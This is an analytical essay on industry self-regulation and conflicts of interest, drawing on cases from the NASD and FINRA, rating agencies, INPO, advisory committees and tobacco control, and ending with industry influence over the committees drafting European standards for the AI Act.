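The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) had known for years about the convention among market makers of avoiding price quotes in odd eighths of a dollar. In June 1990 members of its Trading Committee, which consisted largely of market makers, discussed the convention, and one of them called it an "ethic". The committee left the matter to a dealers' trade association. In 1992 a senior NASD executive wrote a memo to NASD management that described the missing odd eighths and the peer pressure among dealers, and recommended protecting dealers who offered better prices. Management did not investigate.

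Dealers also influenced whom the NASD punished. Its staff needed permission from committees of industry members to bring a disciplinary case, and the same committees then judged it. Staff put substantial effort into cases against firms that traded heavily through a system for filling small orders automatically, which market makers disliked. When those firms filed several thousand complaints in 1994 that dealers had refused to honour their quoted prices, an NASD committee excluded most of them on grounds that its own rules did not support. The association brought only six formal cases of this kind against large firms from 1991 to 1994, then 13 in 1995 after it learned that the SEC was concerned.

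In New York, committees dominated by market-making firms delayed some membership applications from firms likely to use the small-order system and put restrictions on others. This resembles the control over rivals' entry that Stigler described. The NASD also applied the idea of "customer service" to its regulatory work, and its managers asked member firms to rate individual examiners.

The evidence comes close to Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. The favouritism lasted for years, and the SEC traced several rule changes to dealers' trade associations and to dealers on the NASD's committees. The SEC had supervised the NASD throughout and accepted some responsibility.

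### The reforms of 1996

The NASD settled with the SEC in 1996 without admitting or denying the findings. It had already created a board with a majority from outside the industry and put regulation and the Nasdaq market into separate subsidiaries. In the settlement, it agreed to stop letting industry committees decide whether to prosecute and to have professional hearing officers preside over cases, although industry members kept a majority on each hearing panel. It also committed an extra $100 million over five years to surveillance and staff.

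Trading costs did fall, but the drop is hard to attribute to the new board. In January 1997 the SEC began to make dealers compete directly with orders from the public, and Barclay, Christie and colleagues (1999) found in *Effects of Market Reform on the Trading Costs and Depths* that spreads then fell dramatically. Dealers were also under legal pressure. Investors sued 37 firms, which denied wrongdoing but settled for a reported $1.03 billion (The Independent). According to CBS News, 24 of the firms also agreed with the Justice Department to record some of their traders' calls.

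Separating the regulator from the market didn't end the conflict either. Nasdaq paid the regulatory subsidiary more than $138 million for regulation in 2002 and 2003, and the SEC later criticised the subsidiary's work too.

### FINRA's money and board

In 2007 the NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which some people now propose as a model for an AI standards body. FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) counts about 3,200 member firms and 630,000 registered individuals. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join, so a firm that dislikes a decision can't take its fees to another regulator.

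Fees on member firms supply most of FINRA's operating revenue, which was $1.66 billion in 2025. Some of the fees rise with firms' income or with trading volume, so FINRA earns more when the industry prospers. After a good year, its board returned $150 million to the firms. FINRA is a non-profit that aims to break even, so it had reason to return the money, but such refunds also mean that the industry benefits directly when its regulator spends less. The SEC examines FINRA's budget, governance and regulatory work, and FINRA must file any new fee with the SEC for public comment.

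FINRA's board page lists 22 governors: 10 from the industry, 11 from the public and the chief executive. The public governors hold half the seats, so they need one more vote for a majority of the full board. FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) allows up to three more public seats. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors. The board appoints the public governors, who must have no material business relationship with a broker. The chair, Scott Curtis, is chief operating officer of the brokerage firm Raymond James, and FINRA announced in July 2026 that large member firms had re-elected him as a governor.

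The independence test covers current business ties better than ways of thinking or hopes of future work. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes a concern about "composition drift", in which public governors' interests change and the board gradually moves away from public priorities. The rules for advisory committees address the problem of the old Trading Committee more directly. Under FINRA's *Special Notice* (2026), no more than half the members of one committee on trading practices may work in market making or for firms that earn more than a tenth of their revenue from it.

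Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that FINRA has asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold a majority on FINRA's board. If the SEC agrees, the change will end the public-majority requirement, the main structural reform of 1996.

### How well has FINRA protected investors?

FINRA can fine firms, order them to repay customers, and suspend or expel them. In 2025 it barred 187 people from the industry, suspended 235 and expelled one firm. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 disciplinary actions that year, 22 per cent fewer than in 2024 (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). Fines, restitution and surrendered profits together rose 77 per cent to $154 million. But restitution to harmed customers fell 35 per cent to about $15 million, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*.

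FINRA's *Key Statistics* lists 730 new actions for 2024, down from FINRA's figure of 808 for 2020. A law firm counted 552 for 2024. Fewer cases could mean that brokers behaved better or that FINRA looked less hard for misconduct.

Misconduct records are more direct evidence. Egan, Matvos and Seru's *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019) found that about 7 per cent of American financial advisers between 2005 and 2015 had a record of misconduct. These advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but other firms hired many of them. This suggests that FINRA left many repeat offenders in the industry, though the study was possible only because FINRA publishes advisers' records.

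In June 2026 FINRA released a report in which two outside experts made 24 recommendations on enforcement, including time limits that would stop it from investigating some violations more than five years old. National Law Review's *FINRA Considers Substantial Changes to Enforcement Program* says the changes would address many of member firms' longstanding complaints. Some of the changes concern fair procedure and would be reasonable in any enforcement agency, but a time limit could also protect a firm that had hidden its misconduct well.

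Critics of self-regulation often cite Bernard Madoff, whose investment fraud collapsed in December 2008 with about $65 billion in fictitious customer balances. Madoff had been chairman of Nasdaq, and FINRA and the NASD had regularly examined his brokerage firm. A special committee of FINRA's board concluded in 2009 that FINRA had no authority over the investment-advice business in which he ran the fraud, but that its examiners had come across facts they should have pursued.

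The SEC did have that authority and performed no better. Its inspector general reported in 2009 that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had carried out three examinations and two investigations without uncovering the fraud. The inspector general did not find that improper ties to Madoff had influenced the staff. The case is therefore weak evidence on whether industry control made FINRA lenient, since a government agency with no industry governors missed the same fraud.

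The Stanford fraud is harder for FINRA to explain, because member brokers sold the fraudulent bank certificates to the public. The same special committee found that the NASD had received credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. The SEC had suspected Stanford even earlier and also failed to stop him.

### When producers choose their assessor

Credit-rating agencies are private companies that grade the risk that a borrower won't repay a bond. They aren't self-regulatory organisations, but before 2008 American financial rules gave their grades legal effect. Some investors could buy only highly rated bonds, and banks needed less capital to hold them. The bond's issuer chose the agency and paid for the rating.

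Credit rating agencies charged investors until the early 1970s, and their switch to charging issuers provides unusually clear evidence of how the payer affects ratings. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did so for corporate bonds in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than Standard & Poor's. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose until the two no longer differed. The rise was concentrated in bonds with the greatest conflict of interest, such as those expected to bring in larger fees.

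The incentive grew stronger with securities built from mortgages. A few large banks issued most of them, and a bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary view before it hired one. It could also adjust a security until just enough of it qualified for the top grade, AAA. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it rated AAA in 2006.

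Mass downgrades could reflect ratings inflated to please clients, but the agencies' models also underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide, as did many people whom no issuer was paying. Griffin and Tang's *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012) helps to separate the two explanations. For 916 securities backed by pools of debt, it compares the share of each that a leading agency rated AAA with the share the agency's own model supported. The agency frequently rated a larger share AAA than the model supported, and it added most where the model had allowed least. The securities with the largest additions later suffered the worst downgrades. Because the agency made these additions outside the model, an error in the model could not have produced that pattern.

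Competition didn't make credit rating agencies stricter, because issuers wanted high ratings and could take their business to a more generous rival. The SEC had little power over the agencies until a 2006 law required it to register and supervise them. Issuers still pay for most ratings.

### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

Owners of American nuclear plants created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, within months of the Three Mile Island accident. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) says they acted on the recommendation of a presidential panel, while the commentator Jack Devanney stresses that no law or executive order required it. The industry funds and oversees INPO, and unlike FINRA's board, INPO's has nothing close to a public majority.

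The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team, which includes experienced operators on loan from other companies, watches the staff at work and compares what it sees with INPO's standards. INPO then scores the plant from 1 (best) to 5 but doesn't publish the score. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main study of the institute, describes an annual meeting at which the chief executives saw one another's results. Executives who might have ignored a government fine had to face peers who knew their plants were among the worst.

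Rees's title refers to the owners' belief that another serious accident anywhere could close every plant in the country. *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, an older document from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives the same reason for the industry's support of INPO. The owners also have a financial stake in each other's safety, because the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law on nuclear liability, requires all of them to contribute when an accident's costs exceed the plant's own cover. Devanney adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The owners' mutual insurer also considers INPO's scores when it sets premiums, so a bad score costs a plant's owner money even though the score is kept secret.

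Peer pressure sometimes failed. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's own oversight body, repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania during the 1980s, but the plant's owner did little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a harsh assessment of its management, and the two top executives soon left. Rees argues that INPO depends on the NRC, which he calls the "gorilla in the closet", because members know the NRC may act if they ignore their peers. Without the shutdown, INPO's assessment might have achieved as little as its earlier warnings.

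After 1980, unplanned automatic shutdowns at American nuclear plants fell from about seven per reactor a year to fewer than one, and output rose from less than 60 per cent of the maximum to about 90 per cent. The industry's own oversight body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), collected these figures, compared plants and spread the methods of the best ones, so it probably deserves some of the credit. How much is unclear, because every owner joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Davis and Wolfram's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012) associates a 10 per cent rise in operating performance with the sale of plants to companies selling power in competitive markets and the concentration of ownership.

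Fewer reactor shutdowns don't necessarily mean a lower risk of a rare disaster. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through almost the full thickness of the reactor's lid. The damage had taken years, and neither the industry-run Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) nor the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had caught it during their inspections.

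Secrecy makes INPO's record particularly hard to judge. It encourages staff to admit mistakes to inspectors, but it also prevents people who live near a plant from learning the plant's score. The NRC works closely with INPO, an industry body, and the two together prepared *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), the government's account of how well the industry is doing on nuclear safety.

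### What separates the better cases from the worse

| | Government regulator above it | Public majority | Compulsory for producers | One producer's failure hurts the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASD before 1996 | Yes | No | Yes | Slightly |
| FINRA | Yes | Half the seats | Yes | Slightly |
| Rating agencies before 2007 | Barely | No | A rating, but not a particular agency | Slightly |
| INPO | Yes | No | In practice | Severely |

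INPO has the best record in the table without a public majority, so a public majority seems less important than the 1996 reformers assumed. INPO's members lose heavily if one of them has an accident, so their interests in operating safety largely match the public's. Nasdaq dealers had the opposite incentive, because each earned more when all of them kept spreads wide. Public governors are most useful in an industry like that, where members can profit together at their customers' expense.

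Compulsory membership matters because it stops members from threatening to leave. A broker can't replace FINRA with a more lenient regulator, whereas a bank could choose a more lenient rating agency. Compulsory membership also gives existing members power over newcomers, as it did in New York, so someone outside the industry has to check admission decisions.

All the bodies in the table except the rating agencies had a government regulator above them, yet the NASD failed for years. Supervision seems to work only when the supervisor gets its own information and is willing to act on it. The SEC learned of the pricing convention's effects largely through academics, journalists and aggrieved firms. At Peach Bottom, the NRC could shut the plant itself. When a White House commission considered INPO as a model for offshore oil drilling in 2010, its co-chairman said any such body would have to supplement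 strong federal regulation.

Four cases can't settle which condition matters most, but Japan helps test the role of shared exposure. Japanese nuclear operators had their own peer-review body before 2011, and they were as exposed to one another's accidents as the Americans were, since the Fukushima accident eventually led to the shutdown of every reactor in the country. Yet they worked together to resist stricter rules, and their regulator let them. American owners founded INPO just after the Three Mile Island accident, whereas the Japanese operators apparently did not believe that an accident on that scale could happen to them.

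## Which safeguards have been tried, and what is known of their effects?

Researchers have tested the weakest safeguard, disclosure, in controlled experiments, and several of the results were discouraging. Stronger safeguards remove a member's vote, limit the number of producer seats, let producers speak but not vote, or exclude them. Audits show whether bodies follow these rules, but much less evidence exists on whether the rules improve decisions.

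### Disclosure

A member who discloses a conflict can still take part, and colleagues are expected to treat that member's advice with more caution. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that disclosure can backfire.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* describes an experiment in which 147 students acted as advisers or estimators. Estimators guessed the value of the coins in six jars, which held $18.16 on average, and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and read an adviser's suggestion. Advisers examined the jars closely and knew that the values lay between $10 and $30. One group of advisers earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, and the other two groups earned more when it was too high. In one of those two groups, estimators also saw a note in large bold type stating how the adviser was paid.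 Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, gives the full results.

| Average | Shared interest | Conflict, undisclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

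Disclosing the conflict of interest raised advisers' average suggestion by $4, although their private estimates barely changed. The gap between the suggestions and the estimators' guesses grew by only about $2.50, so estimators didn't discount the advice enough, and their average error rose by 30 per cent. Cain suggests that advisers exaggerated to offset the discount they expected and felt freer to mislead people who had been warned.

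The coin task was flawed because most people underestimated the jars' contents, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. The average guess under disclosure was almost exactly right, but only because large errors in both directions cancelled out.

A second experiment, with 261 people, used the sale prices of four houses, which participants could judge better. Each adviser kept the same estimator for all four rounds, and both received feedback before the last two. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a conflict suggested $236,137 when it was undisclosed and $255,394 when they had to disclose it in their own handwriting. In this experiment, estimators discounted the advice significantly. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, conclude that disclosure backfires when people discount biased advice too little, and that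 also showing them unbiased advice can help.

Other experiments have found benefits from disclosure, but Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that many of them made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying on purpose, whereas bias in medicine is often unintentional. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy studied advisers with reputations to protect and concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse, and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. The most encouraging result comes from Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein, who reported in 2014 that advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict tended to avoid it if they would have to disclose it.

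A committee differs from these experiments because its other members may be experts who can check a colleague's claims, but they often learn little from a disclosure. Expert members of American advisory committees report their sources of income but not the amounts on the standard confidential form (Nazzaro, 2008, *Federal Advisory Committee Act*), so the official who reads it can't tell a $500 consulting fee from one of $500,000. Cain adds that mandatory disclosure can lead people to rearrange their interests to fall outside the definition of what must be disclosed, even when this is costly.

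### Recusal on the fishery councils

Eight regional councils propose catch limits and other fishing rules for American federal waters, and many of their voting members fish commercially or work for companies that do. NOAA Fisheries oversees the councils, and its *Financial Disclosure Statements* explains that the system was meant to let knowledgeable people with a stake in fisheries help govern them. According to the agency, in 1986 Congress required members to disclose their financial interests, and in 1996 it barred them from voting on decisions that would have a "significant and predictable effect" on those interests.

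The rule that NMFS proposed in 1997 set the threshold at more than 10 per cent of a fishery's total harvest, or of its marketing or processing. Owning more than 10 per cent of the vessels that use the same type of gear also counts. The Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council (2024) teaches its members a four-step test:

- there is a council decision;
- the member has a financial interest in the fishery it affects;
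- a close causal link connects the decision to that interest;
- the member can expect a substantially disproportionate benefit.

If the answer at any step is no, the member may vote.

Ownership rules help determine which members exceed the threshold and can't vote. NMFS's *Magnuson-Stevens Fishery Conservation and Management Act Provisions* (2020) attributes a company's whole catch to a member who owns at least half of the company, and a proportional share to a member who owns less. If a company lands 20 per cent of a fishery's catch, a member with a 50 per cent stake is assigned the full 20 per cent and can't vote, while a member with a 49 per cent stake is assigned 9.8 per cent and can. NMFS had asked whether a smaller stake might sometimes amount to control, but noted that judging control would require more financial information from members and new expertise at the agency.

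The 10 per cent recusal threshold also does little about interests that a whole industry shares. If no member has more than 10 per cent of a fishery, they can all vote to raise the catch limit, even if they would all profit. A recused member can still join the debate after declaring the interest, and so influence the draft and other members' votes. According to NMFS (2026), disclosure covers lobbying and advocacy as well as fishing, but the percentages used for recusal measure only catch, trade and vessels.

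There is little evidence on whether recusal has changed catch limits. A later reform, in force since 2007, addresses the shared interest more directly by prohibiting councils from setting annual catch limits above the level their scientific committees recommend. Overfishing has declined since then, but Congress tightened other fishing rules at the same time, so the decline can't be credited to this prohibition alone.

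### "Fairly balanced" advisory committees

Balance rules allow members to have interests but are meant to stop any one interest from controlling the committee. The US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires committees that advise the government to be "fairly balanced" in their points of view and the functions they perform. Courts have given agencies broad discretion to decide what this means.

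Outside members of these committees usually have one of two legal roles. Special government employees give their own best judgement on behalf of the government and are subject to conflict-of-interest law. Representatives speak for a group with a stake in the issue, such as an industry, a union or consumers. Because representatives are openly partial, they don't go through a conflict review.

An agency can therefore avoid reviewing an expert's conflicts by calling the expert a representative. *Federal Advisory Committees* (2004), an audit by Congress's watchdog, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined nine departments and agencies. The departments of Agriculture, Energy and the Interior had appointed most or all of their committee members as representatives, including people whose job was to give independent advice. Of the nine, only the Environmental Protection Agency consistently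 collected enough information about its expert members' views to assess whether its committees were balanced. GAO didn't examine whether particular members had conflicts or whether their advice was biased.

The Office of Government Ethics responded with clearer guidance in 2004 and 2005, and said it was concerned that some agencies were using the "representative" label mainly to avoid disclosure forms. But the practice continued through fiscal year 2007. Nazzaro, who presented GAO's follow-up to Congress, found that one agency had listed some representatives as speaking for the advisory committee itself. Across the government, the share of committee members classed as representatives fell only from just over 17 per cent in 2005 to about 16 per cent in 2007. The agency that oversees the committee system could recommend changes but not order them.

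The rules for special government employees don't rule out every conflict either. Members may take part in a matter that affects their outside employer if it affects the employer only as one of a class, such as all pesticide makers. The exemption doesn't cover shares in the employer, and officials can waive the rules for someone whose expertise they need. *Twisted Advice*, by the consumer campaign group CSPI, said that many committees still had members with significant financial conflicts after GAO's reports.

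The balance requirement can still have some force in court. In March 2026, a judge blocked most of Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s appointees to the vaccine committee, partly on that ground. But a court enforcing balance judges the committee's membership, and a balanced committee may still give bad advice.

### One-third limits on standards committees

Private standards bodies have tried to balance interests for more than a century. *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) traces the idea to an international association for testing materials, founded in 1898, which wanted its committees split almost equally between producers and consumers. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) now accredits many of the organisations that write American standards. Its usual criterion is that no interest category should make up more than a third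 of a committee on safety standards, or a majority of any other committee (ANSI, 2025).

The limit is less strict than it sounds. ANSI calls the criteria that set it "historical" and can approve alternatives. A committee that exceeds the limit must try to recruit other members but can keep working. ANSI also prohibits any single interest from dominating the process, but requires a test for dominance only if an affected party complains in writing.

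On a safety committee of 24, the limit allows eight producers. One of ANSI's example voting rules requires approval by two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. If all 24 members vote and the eight producers oppose a draft, it passes only if the other 16 all support it. If one of those 16 abstains instead, the draft gets 15 of 23 votes, or 65 per cent, and fails.

The effect of ANSI's balance rule also depends on how a committee defines its membership categories. ANSI's list of possible categories includes manufacturers as one category and distributors and retailers as another. Both groups might earn money from the same product, and if each filled a third of the seats, together they could pass a standard that everyone else opposed. ANSI forbids creating categories to avoid the balance rule, but separating manufacturers from sellers often has a legitimate purpose.

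Baron and colleagues quote ANSI guidance that a committee can be balanced and still be dominated, or imperfectly balanced without being dominated. In 2019, ISO told national bodies not to use quotas, because technical sectors differ too much. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many internet standards, has no formal balance requirement and relies on open participation. Openness probably helps when outsiders have the time and knowledge to join, but steel-conduit makers used open membership to pack the vote on plastic conduit.

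Voting arithmetic provides a good argument for the one-third limit, but it is much harder to find evidence that committees that follow the limit write safer standards.

### Participation without a vote

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, convenes scientists to judge whether substances and other exposures can cause cancer. It separates the experts who make these judgements from "invited specialists", who have relevant knowledge but also a conflict of interest. According to slides from OEHHA, California's environmental health agency, invited specialists contribute knowledge but can't chair a meeting, draft text that interprets cancer data or help reach the conclusions.

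Companies and other organisations can also send scientists as observers, under stricter rules. IARC lets them speak only when the chair invites them, and not at all during the evaluation. They can't lobby the experts at any time, send them written material, buy them drinks or sit with them at lunch.

Earlier meetings help explain why IARC regulates such small matters. The toxicologist James Huff analysed attendance at meetings on 19 volumes of IARC's reports and classified 69 per cent of observers as aligned with industry and 12 per cent with public health, according to Hazards, a British workplace-safety magazine. Observers had no vote, but Huff thought they had considerable influence because they took full part in discussions. The count relies on one critic's classification and does not show whether observers changed any conclusions. In 2006 IARC defined the separate roles at its meetings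 more clearly and strengthened its handling of conflicts of interest.

Industry groups object that the rules judge scientists by their employer rather than their reasoning. The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical companies, complains that IARC admits scientists from outside academia and research institutes only as observers. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, argues that IARC excludes people with industry ties while treating ties to environmental campaigns and lawsuits more leniently. IARC has sometimes applied its rules to people with ties to campaign groups too. At its 2015 meeting on the weedkiller glyphosate, it allowed a retired American official to take part only as an invited specialist because an environmental group paid him part-time. This one case doesn't show that IARC is consistent. The objection is a reason to apply the same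 test to industry and campaign ties, but it doesn't justify giving companies a vote.

In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) went further and announced a policy to remove nonvoting industry seats from its advisory committees. Under the policy, employees of the companies it regulates can be official members only where the law requires their presence or, rarely, where nobody else has the expertise. They can still attend meetings and present their views.

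BioSpace's *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won't 'Move the Needle Much'* explains why barring industry members from FDA advisory committees may have little effect. A 1997 law appears to require an industry representative on newer committees. The policy also does not address the financial ties of the scientists who vote. The health economist Genevieve Kanter, whose earlier research linked some of those ties to votes, considers them the more important problem. She says industry members could warn a panel about manufacturing or supply problems, which the company seeking approval generally can't raise unless a member asks. The FDA expects the change to increase public trust, but its announcement cites no evidence for this.

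### Excluding the tobacco industry

Article 5.3 of the WHO's tobacco treaty requires governments to protect their tobacco-control policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests", in accordance with national law. The treaty has more than 180 parties. Guidelines the parties adopted in 2008 advise governments not to appoint anyone employed by the tobacco industry to a body that sets or carries out tobacco-control policy. Under the guidelines, officials should meet companies only when regulation makes it necessary, and should do so openly. The guidelines also cover state-owned companies, whereas the League of Nations' 1925 independence clause mentioned dependence on governments but not on firms.

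Governments have unevenly applied Article 5.3 of the WHO's tobacco control treaty, which requires them to protect health policy from the tobacco industry's interests. From 2008 to 2018, the Chinese ministry that oversaw the state tobacco monopoly also led the country's work on the treaty. In the Philippines, a 2003 law gave the industry a seat on the committee that oversees tobacco control, and the industry kept it after the country joined the treaty two years later. Companies can also fund organisations that appear more independent. In 2017 Philip Morris International promised about $80 million a year to a new foundation for a "smoke-free world", and the WHO advised governments not to work with it.

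The Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index, published by tobacco-control groups, scored 90 countries in 2023 and found interference in all of them. It helps to identify governments that ignore Article 5.3 of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, but its publishers campaign for stricter application of the article, and it measures contact and influence rather than smoking. Governments that exclude the industry may also be the ones most willing to raise tobacco taxes and ban advertising, so a fall in smoking would not show that exclusion caused it. The industry's past conduct, including its control of the work behind ISO's cigarette tests, is a stronger argument for the article.

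### The lawsuit over the American tobacco panel

Tobacco companies have also used conflict-of-interest rules against their critics. A 2009 law gave the FDA the power to regulate tobacco and created a scientific panel to advise it. The panel's nine voting members can't have received tobacco-industry money in the previous 18 months. Three other members represent manufacturers and growers but have no vote.

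In February 2011 Lorillard, which made the leading American menthol brand, and R.J. Reynolds sued the FDA. They alleged that three voting members of the panel had conflicts of interest because they consulted for drug companies that sold products to help people quit smoking, or worked as paid expert witnesses against tobacco companies. A menthol ban might increase sales of those products, and an official report critical of menthol might support the witnesses' testimony. In March the panel reported that removing menthol cigarettes from the market would benefit public health.

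A federal judge agreed in July 2014, ordering the FDA to appoint a new panel and barring the agency from using the menthol report. An appeals court overturned the ruling in January 2016, holding that the harms the companies feared, including a possible menthol ban, were too uncertain to give them the right to sue. It did not decide whether the panel members had conflicts.

The companies' complaint had some merit under the Institute of Medicine's definition, since income from a maker of products that help people quit smoking is a secondary interest. The 2009 law barred only tobacco money and left other payments to the general conflict-of-interest rules. But these ties don't show that the panel was wrong about menthol. The FDA's own scientific evaluation, published in 2013, also concluded that menthol cigarettes probably pose a greater risk to public health than other cigarettes. The agency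 proposed a ban in 2022, but the government withdrew the proposal in January 2025.

### The cost in lost expertise

Cooper and Riskind found that expertise on the FDA's drug panels fell after Congress effectively barred members with conflicts, which is the best evidence that exclusion can reduce expertise. This drop doesn't show that the new members made worse decisions. But they also voted for approval more often, so it is unsafe to assume that a panel without financial ties will be stricter.

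How much an oversight body loses by excluding company experts probably depends on whether the important evidence is public. IARC bases its evaluations on publicly available information, so an excluded company scientist can still contribute by publishing a study. The hygienists who set American workplace limits relied on unpublished letters and phone calls from companies, and might have learned much less if they had excluded those companies. A legal duty to provide data can reduce this loss. The 2009 tobacco law requires manufacturers to give the FDA lists of ingredients and research on health effects, so the agency doesn't need to offer them a vote in exchange.

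Some knowledge is harder to obtain this way. An engineer may know from experience that a test won't work in a factory, without having a document that proves it. Invited specialists can supply that kind of knowledge if the voting members know what to ask and at least some of them can judge the answer. Public-majority boards also need members who can do this, because outside members who can't question the industry's experts may end up relying on them.

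## Who writes the European standards for AI?

Most of the detailed duties in the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, concern systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. Providers, the companies that put these systems on the market, must manage risks, use suitable data, allow for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act states these requirements in general terms. Article 9, for example, requires any risk left after precautions to be "acceptable", but gives no figure or test. Private committees, many of whose members work for AI companies, are writing the details.

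### From the Act to a harmonised standard

Since 1985, EU legislators have often set only the essential requirements for a product and left the technical detail to standards bodies. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested for this purpose. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product that follows the standard meets the parts of the law it covers. Companies may ignore the standard, but then must show compliance in another way. Most providers of high-risk AI will assess their own systems, so many systems will go on sale without an outside check.

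The AI standards come from CEN and CENELEC, private organisations whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. The two set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. In May 2023 the Commission asked them for standards on ten aspects of AI, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, and in 2025 it revised the request to match the final Act. The Commission left out a third European body, ETSI, reportedly because it thought American and Chinese companies had become dominant there.

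A draft goes through four stages, which the European Commission described in a 2026 letter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. Experts in one of the committee's working groups write the text.
2. The national bodies put the draft out for public enquiry, when anyone can comment.
3. The national bodies hold a formal vote.
4. The Commission checks the standard against the Act and decides whether to cite it.

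In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC allowed AI drafts to skip the third stage if the national bodies had already approved them in the enquiry vote, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. This saves time but removes the second vote, in which a national body could reject the text as revised in response to comments.

Companies have no vote of their own at any stage. Each national body forms its position in a "mirror committee" of its own members, and its delegation takes that position to JTC 21. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, and governments or the European Parliament can object after it cites one. A company that wants a lenient standard therefore has to work through the drafting groups and the mirror committees.

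### One company in several delegations

A multinational can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch. *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, draws on interviews with more than ten people active in AI standard-setting. Camille Dornier, who had followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, said an expert from one company would sometimes defend a comment by a colleague representing another country. An anonymous expert said that people from seven countries who "all have the same line manager" had made very similar points, which looked like consensus to anyone unaware of the connection.

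Other members may not notice who a speaker works for, because speakers at the meetings give only their name and country, and consultants don't have to say who is paying them. This matters more under a consensus rule than in a ballot, because whoever judges whether the group agrees may mistake seven similar comments for wide support.

The voting stage is harder for a company to control, because it has to win over each mirror committee separately. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. Heads of delegation break the rules if they depart from the agreed national position, but they have some discretion over how to present it. One JTC 21 expert said a delegate could abstain in a way that made everyone else object, or ask for clarification at just the right moment.

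Companies also hold many of the seats on the mirror committees that publish their membership. Industry supplied more than half the members in France and Britain, and 30 of 52 in the Netherlands. Two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society. Many members do little, though. An officer of one national committee thought that about 20 people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. A company that can pay an engineer to attend every meeting may therefore have more influence than its share of the seats suggests.

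Critics also objected that Microsoft hosted a JTC 21 meeting at its Dublin office in February 2024 and that Amazon sponsored one in Turin that November. The European Commission replied in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that national bodies take turns hosting and choose the venue, and that the meeting after Dublin took place at a university. Hosting a meeting is weaker evidence of influence than writing the standards.

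### How many members come from industry?

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory made its own. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, added others named in colleagues' posts, and found a few more through conference profiles and similar pages.

| Background | Members identified | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
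| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |
| Total | 143 | 100% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55 per cent. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, most of which had only one person on the committee. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four current employees each.

Corporate Europe Observatory could not confirm every person's membership, and it missed many members. The Commission put the total at more than 200. If it was exactly 200, the true share from companies and consultancies could be anywhere from 39 to 68 per cent, depending on who the 57 missing people were. Consultants looking for clients may well advertise their membership more than civil servants do, though the group saw no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online.

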